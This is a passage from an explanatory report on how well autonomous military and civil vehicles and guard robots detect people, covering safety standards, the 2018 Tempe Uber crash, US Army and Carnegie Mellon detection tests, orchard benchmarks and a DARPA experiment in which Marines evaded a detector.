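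In fog with visibility below 200 metres, one lidar also reported objects well outside its set area, whereas without fog its detection area matched the set area fairly closely. A radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 square metres, but the radar's area was split into patches with gaps between them. A brochure that gave only the total would make the two sensors look equal, although a person could be standing in one of the gaps. Meltebrink and colleagues present these maps as examples of the method. Most come from a single stationary lidar, and the dummy represents a running child, so the maps do not give a miss rate for a soldier lying down.

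IEC TS 62998, a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers this kind of evidence for sensors that protect people, including outdoors. It requires the manufacturer to establish both the sensor's ability to detect a person in the intended surroundings and the reliability of its electronics. For the supply vehicle, the manufacturer would have to state the range at which the sensor detects a prone soldier in rain, fog and low sun, and the conditions in which it cannot. The army could then write those limits into the operating envelope.

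ISO 21448 deals with the same gap for whole road vehicles. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare from a wet road or an unusual posture, and classify situations as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They search for unknown hazardous situations, then remove the known ones by improving the design or restricting the vehicle's use.

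The detector that never recognises a soldier curled up under a groundsheet fits this scheme well. The posture changes from an unknown hazard to a known one only when testers happen to stage it. Testers can never prove that they have found every hazard, so the developer still has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in the supply vehicle's safety case might be that the vehicle will strike no more than one person in a million hours. Separate claims would support it, covering how often the vehicle meets people who will not move, how many of them the detector misses, and how often the radar fails to trigger the brakes. The developer must also keep looking for evidence against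 these claims once the vehicle is in use. If patrols start finding wounded soldiers on the closed track, the claim about encounters has failed, even if the vehicle has not yet hit anyone.

The standard does not set a pass mark for detection or a number of test miles. This makes it usable for almost any machine, but it also lets a developer choose the claims and build a persuasive case around a weak claim. An independent assessor therefore has to be competent and willing to reject such a case.

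Farm and earth-moving machines have their own standards for rough, sloping ground. ISO divided its farm standard, ISO 18497, into four parts in 2024. One part covers systems that protect against obstacles, and another covers the zones in which machines work autonomously. Two years earlier, Meltebrink and colleagues wrote that farm machinery still had no standard for validating how well sensors perceive people. ISO 17757, for earth-moving and mining machines, relies heavily on an autonomous operating area that the site operator controls and that people and crewed vehicles enter only under set procedures. A mine makes up for poor detection on rough ground by controlling who is there, as the company commander did by closing the track. Neither standard sets a general limit on how often a machine may miss a person in tall grass.

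### Automatic braking for pedestrians on American roads

People walk onto public roads without training or permission, and carmakers cannot control who is there. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the brakes must act at forward speeds above 6.2 miles per hour (10 kilometres per hour) when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The pedestrian requirement applies up to 45 miles per hour (73 kilometres per hour).

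In the track tests, the car must not touch the dummy. The car's speed starts at 10 kilometres per hour and goes up to between 50 and 65, depending on the scenario. An adult dummy crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks along it, and these tests are run in daylight and in darkness, on low beams and on high beams. In another test, run only in daylight and with the car going up to 50 kilometres per hour, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The rule also tests for false alarms. The car drives over a steel plate and then between two parked cars, and must not brake hard for either.

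This is one of the few official tests that quantify both errors, but each scenario covers a narrow case. All the dummies are upright and follow the same specification as the farm dummy in its original clothing. By the rule of three, even 29 runs without a miss would show only that the miss rate for similar dummies is probably below 1 in 10.

The rule's future is also uncertain. NHTSA set a compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. It amended the rule in November 2024 after carmakers and others petitioned against parts of it, then delayed the amendments in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025). Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect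 and in what form.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's lidar, radar, cameras and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

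| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Car travelled at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn, several times | Nowhere or along the next lane | No response |
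| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Software held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm sounded; software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

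The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her from then on. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and then usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

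Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 108 metres from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her. It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. Braking 2.6 seconds before impact, with about 50 metres left, would still have prevented the collision.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder or more abruptly than those limits allowed. In such cases, Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car covered almost 19 metres during that second, and the operator received no warning. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the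 collision. It could not, so the car was designed to slow gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensor performance, so the real result might have been worse. The simulations still suggest that a simple second system could have made a large difference.

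The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked recordings of operators' behavior. Long, uneventful drives make operators inattentive, and she had already completed this route 73 times under automatic control.

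In the US Army's terms, the software detected the pedestrian but failed to classify her, though braking did not require it to know what she was. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a count of equipment faults would not have revealed the problem. Uber's fleet had also driven the same route about 50,000 times, but had apparently encountered too few people crossing mid-block to expose the weakness.

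Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. It also left Volvo's braking system available and brought back the second operator.

### What an army could adopt

ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards that arise in military use, on public roads, in explosive surroundings or with dangerous loads. It also excludes remotely controlled trucks. An army could still use most of it for a driverless pallet truck in a depot with fences, concrete floors and trained staff, and assess the hazards of ammunition separately.

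The equipment requirements also make sense for the supply vehicle on the farm track. Brake failure is just as dangerous there, and level d is a reasonable starting point for the brakes. But the army would have to recalculate the failure rates, because mud, vibration and nearby explosions will wear out a scanner faster than factory conditions do.

The rules about people are harder to transfer. Soldiers in the company are in some ways closer to factory workers than to pedestrians, because their commander can brief them on the vehicle and order them to keep off its track. These measures do not help with a farmer or a neighbouring unit that missed the briefing, and a wounded soldier may know the rule but be unable to move.

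Civil sites can also make people easier to detect. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot whose operators required everyone nearby to wear a high-visibility vest. The vests' reflective strips return a strong lidar signal, so the software could look for bright points. Soldiers on a rear supply route could wear something similar, but near the front the strips may also make them visible to enemy night-vision equipment. The robot's lidar could also miss a prone soldier, because its 16 beams were two degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about half a metre at a distance of 15 metres.

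An army would therefore need its own test bodies. The truck standard's dark test surface is a sensible precaution for laser scanners, but camouflage cloth often reflects near-infrared light about as strongly as leaves do, which makes a soldier hard to tell from a bush. Realistic test bodies would lie in vegetation, wear current uniforms, and give off heat if the vehicle has a thermal camera.

The civil rules about stopping assume that a needless stop does little harm, but under fire it can be dangerous. The army will probably feel the same pressure as Uber did to delay braking until the software has high confidence in a detection. At 10 metres a second, a one-second delay would lengthen the supply vehicle's stopping distance from 17.5 metres to 27.5.

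Slowing down early seems better than waiting. If the software keeps reclassifying an object near the robot's path, that is a reason to slow down, even if no single classification would justify a stop. A separate radar brake, like the one proposed for the supply vehicle, is also worth having, provided engineers decide in advance which system controls the brakes and check whether the sensors interfere with each other. Otherwise the army may switch it off, as Uber did.

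ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are probably the easiest to adopt, since neither requires a fence or a smooth floor. Both depend on knowing how people near the vehicle behave, which carmakers can learn over years on roads that change slowly. At the front, a few days of shelling may change where soldiers sleep and whether civilians use the track, and enemy soldiers have good reason to hide from the sensors. The army would have to revisit its safety case each time people's behavior changed, and might have to withdraw the vehicle until it had done so.

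## Off-road detection tests by the US Army and Carnegie Mellon

Under civil standards, an army must still measure for itself how often a detector misses people in rough country. The US Army Research Laboratory investigated this in the 2000s in five studies of ground robots driving near pedestrians. It worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, and the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a research consortium that the laboratory sponsored.

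The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked on human detection with Army funding. According to JPL's project page, *Human Detection*, both trained operators and untrained bystanders might be near the vehicle, so the system had to detect people reliably from zero range out to at least many tens of metres, in varied conditions, with a delay of only hundreds of milliseconds.

### Scripted walks past a moving robot

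*A final evaluation of pedestrian detection and tracking from a moving platform* (Bodt and Camden, 2010) describes the last of the five studies, which compared six algorithms in 2009 on NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Some algorithms used laser scanners, which measured either a single flat slice of the scene or a full three-dimensional view. Others used stereo cameras, which measure distance from small differences between two views of the same scene.

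The testers varied the vehicle's speed, the walkers' speed and the amount of clutter around them. They choreographed the walks so that the sensors had a similar view of each person in all conditions. Otherwise, a walker might be closer to the vehicle on slow runs than on fast ones, and nobody could tell whether speed or distance had caused a miss.

The testers also needed to know where the walkers really were. Bodt, Camden and colleagues (2010), in *Performance Measurements for Evaluating Static and Dynamic Multiple Human Detection and Tracking*, describe an independent tracking system that recorded their positions, and a live display that helped the testers catch recording errors early. The tracking system had to be independent because anyone the robot's own sensors missed would otherwise have been missing from the count of people as well as from the count of detections.

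Each algorithm reported only the tracks it classified as human, and the testers marked each report as correct, a misclassification or a false positive. A misclassification was presumably a real object, such as a barrel, that the algorithm mistook for a person, while a false positive corresponded to no object. The difference matters because a vehicle should stop for a barrel in its path, even if it mistakes the barrel for a person.

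The testers also recorded how far away each person was when the algorithm first detected them, and how long it tracked them. The distance is more useful for the supply vehicle on the farm track, which needs 17.5 metres to stop when travelling at 10 metres a second.

The main study tested detection of people walking upright. Side experiments tested groups, curved paths, walkers who passed behind obstacles, and other postures. Using upright walkers was a sensible way to compare algorithms, because their movements are easy to choreograph and repeat. But the main study provides little evidence about detecting people who cannot step out of the way, who are most at risk from the supply vehicle.

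### How errors in two stages multiply

JPL developed a stereo-camera system for the same Army programme and installed it on the XUV, an experimental driverless vehicle built by General Dynamics Robotic Systems. *Detecting Pedestrians with Stereo Vision*, by Howard, Matthies and colleagues, gives separate figures for the system's two main stages, so readers can see where the misses arise.

The first stage detects anything vertical. The software measures the distance to each point in the image, plots the points on an overhead map of the ground, and marks the places where many points stack up. People, trees, poles and fences all produce such stacks. In one of JPL's scenes, the software marked ten regions, two of which contained people.

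Distant people are hard to mark in this way because a stereo camera's distance errors grow with the square of the distance. Let Z be the distance, B the gap between the two cameras, and f the focal length measured in pixels. If the software matches a point in the two images one pixel wrongly, the distance is wrong by about

ΔZ ≈ Z² / fB

JPL's cameras were half a metre apart and took images 1,024 pixels wide across a 60-degree view, giving a focal length f of about 887 pixels. A one-pixel error then shifts a point by about 20 centimetres at 10 metres, 1.4 metres at 25 metres, and 5.6 metres at 50 metres. On a map with squares of equal size, the points from one distant person scatter over many squares and no longer form a stack.

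Howard and colleagues dealt with this by drawing the map differently. One axis is the direction to the point, θ, and the other is the inverse of its distance, d:

d = 1 / √(x² + y²),  θ = tan⁻¹(y / x)

Squares on this map cover more ground the farther they are from the vehicle, matching the cameras' measurements, which become less precise with distance. In about 500 hand-labelled images, the first stage found 90 per cent of people out to 25 metres and 85 per cent out to 45 metres. The second figure includes the people within 25 metres, so the rate for those between 25 and 45 metres must be lower than 85 per cent. If half of the people stood in that range, for example, it would be 80 per cent.

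The second stage separates people from the other vertical objects by measuring how widely the points in a region spread horizontally and vertically. For upright people, the standard deviation is about 0.15 metres horizontally and 0.50 metres vertically, with little variation from person to person. The team trained this classifier on 200 images and tested it on 300 others. Within 20 metres, it recognised 80 per cent of people and mistook 2 per cent of other objects for people. Within 50 metres, the figures were 75 and 3 per cent.

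A person counts as detected only if both stages succeed, so the success rates multiply:

| | First stage finds the region | Second stage recognises a person | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer people | 90% (to 25 m) | 80% (to 20 m) | 72% |
| All people | 85% (to 45 m) | 75% (to 50 m) | 64% |

The last column is calculated from JPL's figures and is only approximate, because the ranges and test images differ between the stages. It still shows that a system can miss more than one person in four even when each stage detects at least four in five. Of 100 nearer people, the first stage misses 10 and the second misses another 18. A perfect classifier would detect those 18 but still miss the first 10, because it never examines the places where they are standing.

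When two detectors work side by side, like the supply vehicle's camera and radar, the miss rates multiply instead. Two independent channels that each miss 10 per cent will together miss 1 per cent, whereas two stages in a row with the same miss rates will together miss 19 per cent. A buyer therefore needs to know how a system combines its parts as well as how good each part is.

In the scene with ten regions, eight contained no person, so a false-alarm rate of 2 to 3 per cent would produce 16 to 24 false alarms in 100 similar images. That may be tolerable on an open road with a few poles, but the same classifier would raise many more false alarms along a hedge, where the first stage marks many more regions.

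These rates are for single images, and a vehicle gets many images of each person as it approaches. How much the extra images help depends on why the person was missed. At long range, the first stage mostly missed people standing close to another vertical object, because the two merged on the map. They may separate as the vehicle gets closer and the map becomes finer. At short range, the map was instead so fine that it split one person into several regions, such as an arm, a leg and a torso.

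Howard and colleagues did not count a merged region as a detection, because two objects at once can confuse a classifier. A vehicle that stopped for every vertical object would have stopped for the merged one too, so using a classifier can cause a vehicle to miss a stop that a simpler one would have made.

The team said it had deliberately simplified the system by assuming that people are upright. The first stage searches for vertical surfaces, and a soldier lying down has very little vertical surface. If his head is towards the vehicle, his body is perhaps 30 centimetres high, or about 11 pixels at 25 metres. Even if the first stage marks him, the second will probably reject him. Someone lying across the track is wide and low, roughly the reverse of the pattern the classifier has learned. The rates in the table therefore cannot be used for a prone soldier, even as a rough guide.

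JPL also used movement to detect people. The software predicted how the scene should look after the vehicle had moved, then looked for differences. It detected a pedestrian crossing the road 50 metres away. But movement directly towards or away from the camera changes the image very little, so people walking along the pavement produced only a weak response. A soldier walking ahead of the vehicle along the farm track would also produce a weak response, and a sleeping soldier would produce none.

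### A walker lost in tall grass

Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute took part in the same Army programme with a tracker based on laser scanners. *Moving object detection with laser scanners* (Mertz, Navarro-Serment and colleagues, 2013) describes an off-road test in which four people walked alongside an XUV. A driver took the vehicle 92 metres at about 1 metre a second.

| Walker's position | Times the track broke | Share of time with a valid speed estimate |
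|---|---|---|
| Ahead, crossing from side to side | 4 | 96% |
| Close behind | 10 | 79.5% |
| Close behind | 9 | 96.4% |
| Farther behind, partly through tall grass | 57 | 28% |

For part of the run, the tracker started a new track for the fourth walker every tenth of a second, even though the scanners had a clear view of the walker. This happened because the software groups laser points into objects by adding a point to a group if the gap between them is small enough, so a leg next to a clump of grass becomes part of the clump. JPL's camera system had the same weakness with people standing in full view beside posts and trees.

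When the software loses a track, it also loses its record of the person's movement. The tracker gives each new track a speed of zero and needs several scans to correct it. In one example, a person walking at a steady 2 metres a second had no valid speed for the first 0.8 seconds. If the track restarts every tenth of a second, the software never calculates a valid speed, and a walking person looks stationary for as long as the restarts continue. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar fault, though its software lost the history because the classification kept changing.

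This was only one run with four people, and Mertz and colleagues warn that broken tracks depend heavily on the situation. Still, the fourth walker's results differed greatly from those of the other three, and the explanation fits how the software works.

A further step decided which tracked objects were human by scoring each one on its size, how far it had travelled, and how much its apparent size and speed fluctuated. The distance test screens out barrels and posts. The fluctuation tests screen out bushes, whose outline changes from scan to scan because they bend and let some of the laser light through. A soldier lying still in waving grass would probably score badly on every test except size.

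The classifier found 80 per cent of moving people and mistook 2.7 per cent of other objects for people. The test contained 5,605 examples of people and 55,241 of other objects, so about 4,480 of the software's reports would have been correct and about 1,490, or a quarter, would have been false. It did worse on people who were standing still. A later version, which used the full three-dimensional shape of each object, improved the results for both groups, particularly people standing still.

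The 80 per cent figure also overstates how well the system detected people. The team labelled the objects that the tracker had reported and used those labels as the correct answers, so people the tracker had missed, such as someone who had merged with the grass, were left out. As with JPL's system, the figure covers only the second of two stages, but here there is no figure for the first. Each object also counted once per scan, so one walker in view for a minute could supply several hundred examples.

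With a different laser scanner, the system detected people up to 60 metres away and classified them better within 35 metres. The recording used for this test contained no vegetation and nobody standing still.

The same tracker was used earlier on city buses to warn drivers about people and vehicles alongside. It once failed to detect a person in dark clothes on a rainy day, perhaps because the wet cloth reflected the laser light away from the scanner or the dark cloth absorbed it. The scanner received too little light for grouping and classification to matter.

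The bus project also tried to detect people who fell near the bus. A scanner that measures a flat slice at a fixed height loses a person who drops below it, so the team used such disappearances to trigger a warning. If a pedestrian close to the bus vanished without passing behind something, the system warned that the person might be under the bus. After tuning, it gave the right warning in all 12 staged falls. In normal service, it also gave about two false warnings an hour, and the team left the function switched off because each warning would have required the driver to stop and look.

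A military vehicle could use the same idea for soldiers who drop to the ground in front of it, and more false warnings might be acceptable if the vehicle only had to slow down. The idea would not help with a soldier already lying there when the vehicle arrived.

### Faster vehicles and darkness

By 2012, the research institute SRI had combined laser and stereo sensors in one system. In *Multi-Modal Pedestrian Detection on the Move*, Kira, Southall and colleagues (2012) describe using a lidar with eight layers of beams to detect people within 30 metres, and stereo cameras to detect them from 30 to 50 metres or slightly farther. They designed the system for a vehicle moving at up to 40 kilometres an hour. For night work, they proposed pairing the lidar with two infrared cameras. The lidar would show where to look and how large a person should appear, and software would search that part of the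 infrared image for a human shape.

The supply vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, given the reaction delay and brakes assumed for it. A first detection at 30 metres would leave less than a second to spare, while one at 50 metres would leave about two and a half seconds. That extra time is a good reason to add the cameras.

However, range and speed do not show how many people the system misses. SRI's *Pedestrian Detection from Moving Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, which describes similar work for a Navy bomb-disposal project, claims detection of moving and stationary people by day and night. It also states that combining sensors raises the detection rate and lowers the false-alarm rate, but gives neither rate. Without those rates, it is hard to assess a developer's claim that a robot can navigate safely in crowds.

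### From city streets to orchards

Cameras and neural networks improved quickly in the following years, mainly because carmakers and universities had large collections of labelled street pictures. In 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center asked whether that progress would carry over to farm machinery. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* describes the recordings they made to find out. The researchers knew of no earlier public benchmark for detecting people off-road.

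The researchers doubted that street pictures would be enough, because pedestrians in a city mostly stand or walk, whereas orchard workers crouch, bend, climb ladders and reach into trees. Branches hide the workers from the side and weeds from below. The leaves around them form a busy pattern that moves in the wind and changes with the season. City benchmarks also left out many hard cases. Daimler's scored only fully visible people, and others excluded people who appeared very small.

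The team concentrated on cameras to keep costs down and because lidar alone cannot always distinguish a person from a plant that the tractor should drive over.

Between 2013 and 2015, the researchers recorded video in a commercial orange grove in Florida and an apple orchard in Pennsylvania. They mounted a pair of cameras on a tractor in the grove and on a pickup truck in the orchard, and drove at about 8 kilometres an hour. The collection holds 76,662 labelled images of people, in 455 videos, along with many images that contain nobody. The benchmark uses about 19,000 of these empty images to measure false alarms.

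As in the Army's tests, the team followed a script. Volunteers stood or crouched in the middle of the row, at its edge, partly inside a tree, or in a gap where a tree was missing. They also walked towards the vehicle, away from it and across its path, and in one sequence a seated person stood up and left as the vehicle approached. The researchers used mannequins for falls and for people lying in the row, so that nobody had to lie in front of a tractor. Some rows in the orange grove were drainage channels a metre deep, where tall weeds covered much of whatever was on the ground.

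Annotators drew a box around the visible part of each person and recorded how much of the body was hidden. They began labelling once the person was at least 20 pixels wide. The team then divided the recordings into groups for training, tuning and final testing. All the videos of one person in one outfit went in the same group, so a detector could not score well simply by recognising a jacket it had seen in training.

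### Cover, posture and distance

The researchers compared four detectors. RPN+BF ranked first on Caltech's street benchmark. MS-CNN ranked first on KITTI, another street benchmark, among detectors with public code. DetectNet was a general-purpose detector from the chip maker NVIDIA. The team designed the fourth, Multiscale Foveal Context (MFC), which examines a large area around each possible person for clues such as a shadow on the ground. The team trained all four on the orchard images, so the results show how well the street methods adapt when trained on suitable images.

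The score is the share of people detected, averaged over several limits on false alarms, from one in ten images to one in a thousand. With these cameras, the limits range from roughly one false alarm a second to one every two minutes. The score is also averaged over five standards, from loose to strict, for how well the detector's box must fit the person. A low score can therefore reflect badly placed boxes as well as missed people, so 100 minus the score overstates the percentage of people a vehicle would fail to notice.

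| People in the test images | RPN+BF | MS-CNN | DetectNet | MFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 44.2 | 54.6 | 9.0 | 59.4 |
| More than 70% visible | 52.1 | 60.7 | 10.5 | 67.3 |
| 30 to 70% visible | 31.8 | 40.9 | 6.1 | 47.2 |
| Less than 30% visible | 9.9 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Large in the image | 59.7 | 72.7 | 17.3 | 69.0 |
| Medium | 67.7 | 59.5 | 4.4 | 70.7 |
| Small | 15.7 | 30.3 | 1.7 | 47.6 |
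| Usual postures | 48.8 | 59.5 | 10.2 | 62.7 |
| Unusual postures | 14.0 | 19.1 | 0.7 | 41.1 |
| Staying in one place | 40.5 | 53.0 | 10.5 | 56.4 |
| Moving | 57.9 | 60.0 | 7.8 | 70.4 |

(The text of *Comparing Apples and Oranges* quotes higher MFC scores than its table for two of these rows: 26 for people less than 30 per cent visible and 66 for small ones. MFC leads RPN+BF by a wide margin either way.)

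Vegetation lowered every detector's score. MFC lost 20 points when between 30 and 70 per cent of the body was visible, and 50 points when less than 30 per cent was. Human viewers often cannot find the person in a single image from the last group, so the researchers left it out of the standard test set. The exclusion is fair to the detectors, but a vehicle may still run over somebody with only an arm visible.

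The detectors differed more in how well they handled unusual postures. RPN+BF's score fell from 48.8 to 14.0 and MS-CNN's from 59.5 to 19.1, while MFC's fell from 62.7 to 41.1. The researchers attribute MFC's lead to its separate templates for wide, low outlines. A detector that fits one model to everybody will tend to do poorly on a posture that makes up only a few per cent of its training images. The unusual postures include being on a ladder, falling and lying down, so none of these scores measures detection of prone people alone.

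People who appeared medium-sized in the images were mostly 10 to 20 metres from the camera, so most of those who appeared small were probably farther away. RPN+BF's score fell 52 points between medium and small, and MFC's fell 23. That drop is acceptable for the tractor, which at 8 kilometres an hour would stop in less than 2 metres if it had the supply vehicle's delay and brakes. The supply vehicle, at 10 metres a second, has to detect people at the distances where the scores drop. A higher-resolution camera would help, because the same person would fill more pixels than in these images, which were only 720 pixels wide.

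All but one of the detectors scored higher on moving people, although none of them used movement to detect people. The researchers point out that the moving people were hidden less often and spent less time far away. The laser tracker had trouble with people standing still for a different reason, partly because it used a test that counted against stationary objects. A better camera position might close the detectors' gap between moving and stationary people, but the laser tracker needed a new classifier.

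Lowering DetectNet's threshold past a certain point produced more false alarms without finding any more people. Nobody could therefore have tuned it to meet a strict limit on misses, however many needless stops they accepted.

### Which pictures the detector learns from

The team also trained MFC on different sets of pictures and compared the scores.

| Training images | Score in the orange grove | Score in the apple orchard | Score for unusual postures |
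|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges only | 52.0 | 43.4 | 13.0 |
| Apples only | 41.9 | 61.1 | 37.6 |
| Both orchards | 59.1 | 65.8 | 41.1 |
| Both orchards and city streets | 56.5 | 62.9 | 38.1 |

A person detector trained only on data from an orange grove scored 22 points lower in an apple orchard than one trained on data from both, although the two settings look much alike to people. An army that trains a detector at one base should expect a similar loss when the vehicle moves to another region, and would have to test the detector again there.

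Adding street pictures to the training data slightly lowered almost every score, apart from a small gain for people who appeared small, who are common in street pictures. Adding orchard pictures, however, improved the detection of pedestrians in the city. The researchers suggest that the orchard pictures are more varied, so training on the street pictures added little, but they acknowledge that the result may be specific to these collections. This is inconvenient for an army, because street pictures are plentiful but pictures of people in rough country are scarce.

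The last column, which scores detection of unusual postures, is the most relevant to a soldier on the ground. The apple training set was about a third smaller than the orange one, but training on it nearly tripled this score. About one in six apple images showed an unusual posture, compared with one in seventeen orange images. However, most of the unusual postures in the collection come from the apple orchard, so a detector trained there has also been trained on the background, which may account for some of the difference. The result still suggests a few thousand pictures of people lying down may improve a supply vehicle's detector more than a much larger number of pictures of people standing.

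### Soldiers instead of fruit pickers

Orchard workers are in one respect easier to find than soldiers. Their clothes were as varied as in a city, and the colours often stood out against the mostly green and brown background. Camouflage removes that contrast, so detectors would probably score lower on soldiers in uniform than they did in the orchards, even if everything else stayed the same.

Howard and colleagues were more optimistic about camouflage. They reported that stereo cameras worked extremely well on upright people in many kinds of clothing, including camouflage. This is plausible, because stereo software works by matching patterns between two images, and camouflage has plenty of pattern. But their claim is about measuring the distance to a person, and it does not cover people lying down. They also gave no separate detection rates for people in camouflage.

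Thermal cameras can also help detect camouflaged people. JPL ran its stereo software unmodified on infrared images so that the vehicle could work at night, but the published rates come from ordinary images. Software that searches for an upright shape will also struggle as much with a prone soldier in the dark as in daylight, however brightly the body shows.

Newer work has addressed parts of the problem separately. Ono's 2025 camera recognises clothing by its reflected light and does not need an upright outline. The 2026 tracking system, which its developers tested partly on footage of soldiers, can keep an estimated position for someone who goes out of sight. Neither result shows how far away a moving ground vehicle would first detect a camouflaged soldier lying in grass.

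The JPL, Carnegie Mellon and SRI results include no separate detection rate for people lying down. JPL's rates cover only upright people, Carnegie Mellon's published score combines mannequins lying in weeds with people on ladders, and SRI's accounts contain no detection rates. An army could get this figure by combining existing methods. It could lay uniformed mannequins along a real supply route, drive towards them at working speed, and use independent tracking of the kind NIST supplied to record the distance at first detection. Each approach would count as one trial, even if the vehicle never detected the mannequin.

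## Tests of robots that watch for people

A robot that guards a position usually only raises an alarm, and a soldier decides how to respond. The people the robot most needs to detect may be trying hard to get past it, unlike soldiers asleep beside a supply track.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

DARPA's Squad X programme aimed to give infantry squads sensors and robots that would warn them of nearby threats. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts one of its experiments in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as told to him by Phil Root, who had managed Squad X. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they played against the robot, which stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Any Marine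 who touched it undetected would win.

Eight Marines tried to approach the system undetected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two others hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly as they approached. Another walked up holding fir branches in front of him.

Scharre's explanation is that the developers had trained the software on people walking, and these people did not look like that. Root told him that a moving tank still looks like a tank, but a walking person looks different from a standing one. Engineers call it distributional shift when the situations in use differ from those in the training data.

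More time in view did not help either, although somersaulting 300 metres presumably takes several minutes.

The story is an anecdote, though, and DARPA has published no data to support it. It gives no confidence threshold or false alarm count, and nobody reports how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up on the same day. If it detected nearly all of them, Scharre's explanation is very likely right. If it was a weak detector in general, the tricks may have mattered less than they seem to. A detector that caught 30 per cent of everybody would miss eight people in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and more often if several of them used the same trick.

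A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider, in *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), that the story appeared to describe an early prototype test in a part of the programme called Squad X Core Technologies. The spokesperson said that in the next experiment the team showed a detection ability that "exceeded expectations" in a far more challenging environment. That may well be true, but the spokesperson gave no figures, so the claim is no stronger as evidence than the anecdote.

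The experiment is also old. Its date is unclear, but it probably took place between the announcement of the first Core Technologies contracts (DARPA, 2016) and the follow-on programme's first test in 2018. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do in 2023. By 2019, the robots in Squad X carried ground radar as well as cameras, according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). Radar should make it easier to detect a cardboard box moving towards the robot, but DARPA's account gives no detection rates for these robots either.

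### Postures missing from the training data

A recent experiment tests Scharre's explanation. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, used a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera to record people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. They then trained ten detectors twice, once on all the recordings and once without the people lying down, and scored them on people between 5 and 30 metres away.

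Without those examples, every detector scored between 0 and 0.3 out of 100 on people lying down. The overall scores barely reflected this. The best detector's overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4, while its score for people lying down fell from 18.4 to 0.2.

Even detectors trained on people lying down scored no higher than 23.8 at detecting them, so a lack of training data was only part of the problem. The scoring is strict, however, because the software has to fit a three-dimensional box closely around each person. Even on standing people, no detector scored above about 36 with the full training set.

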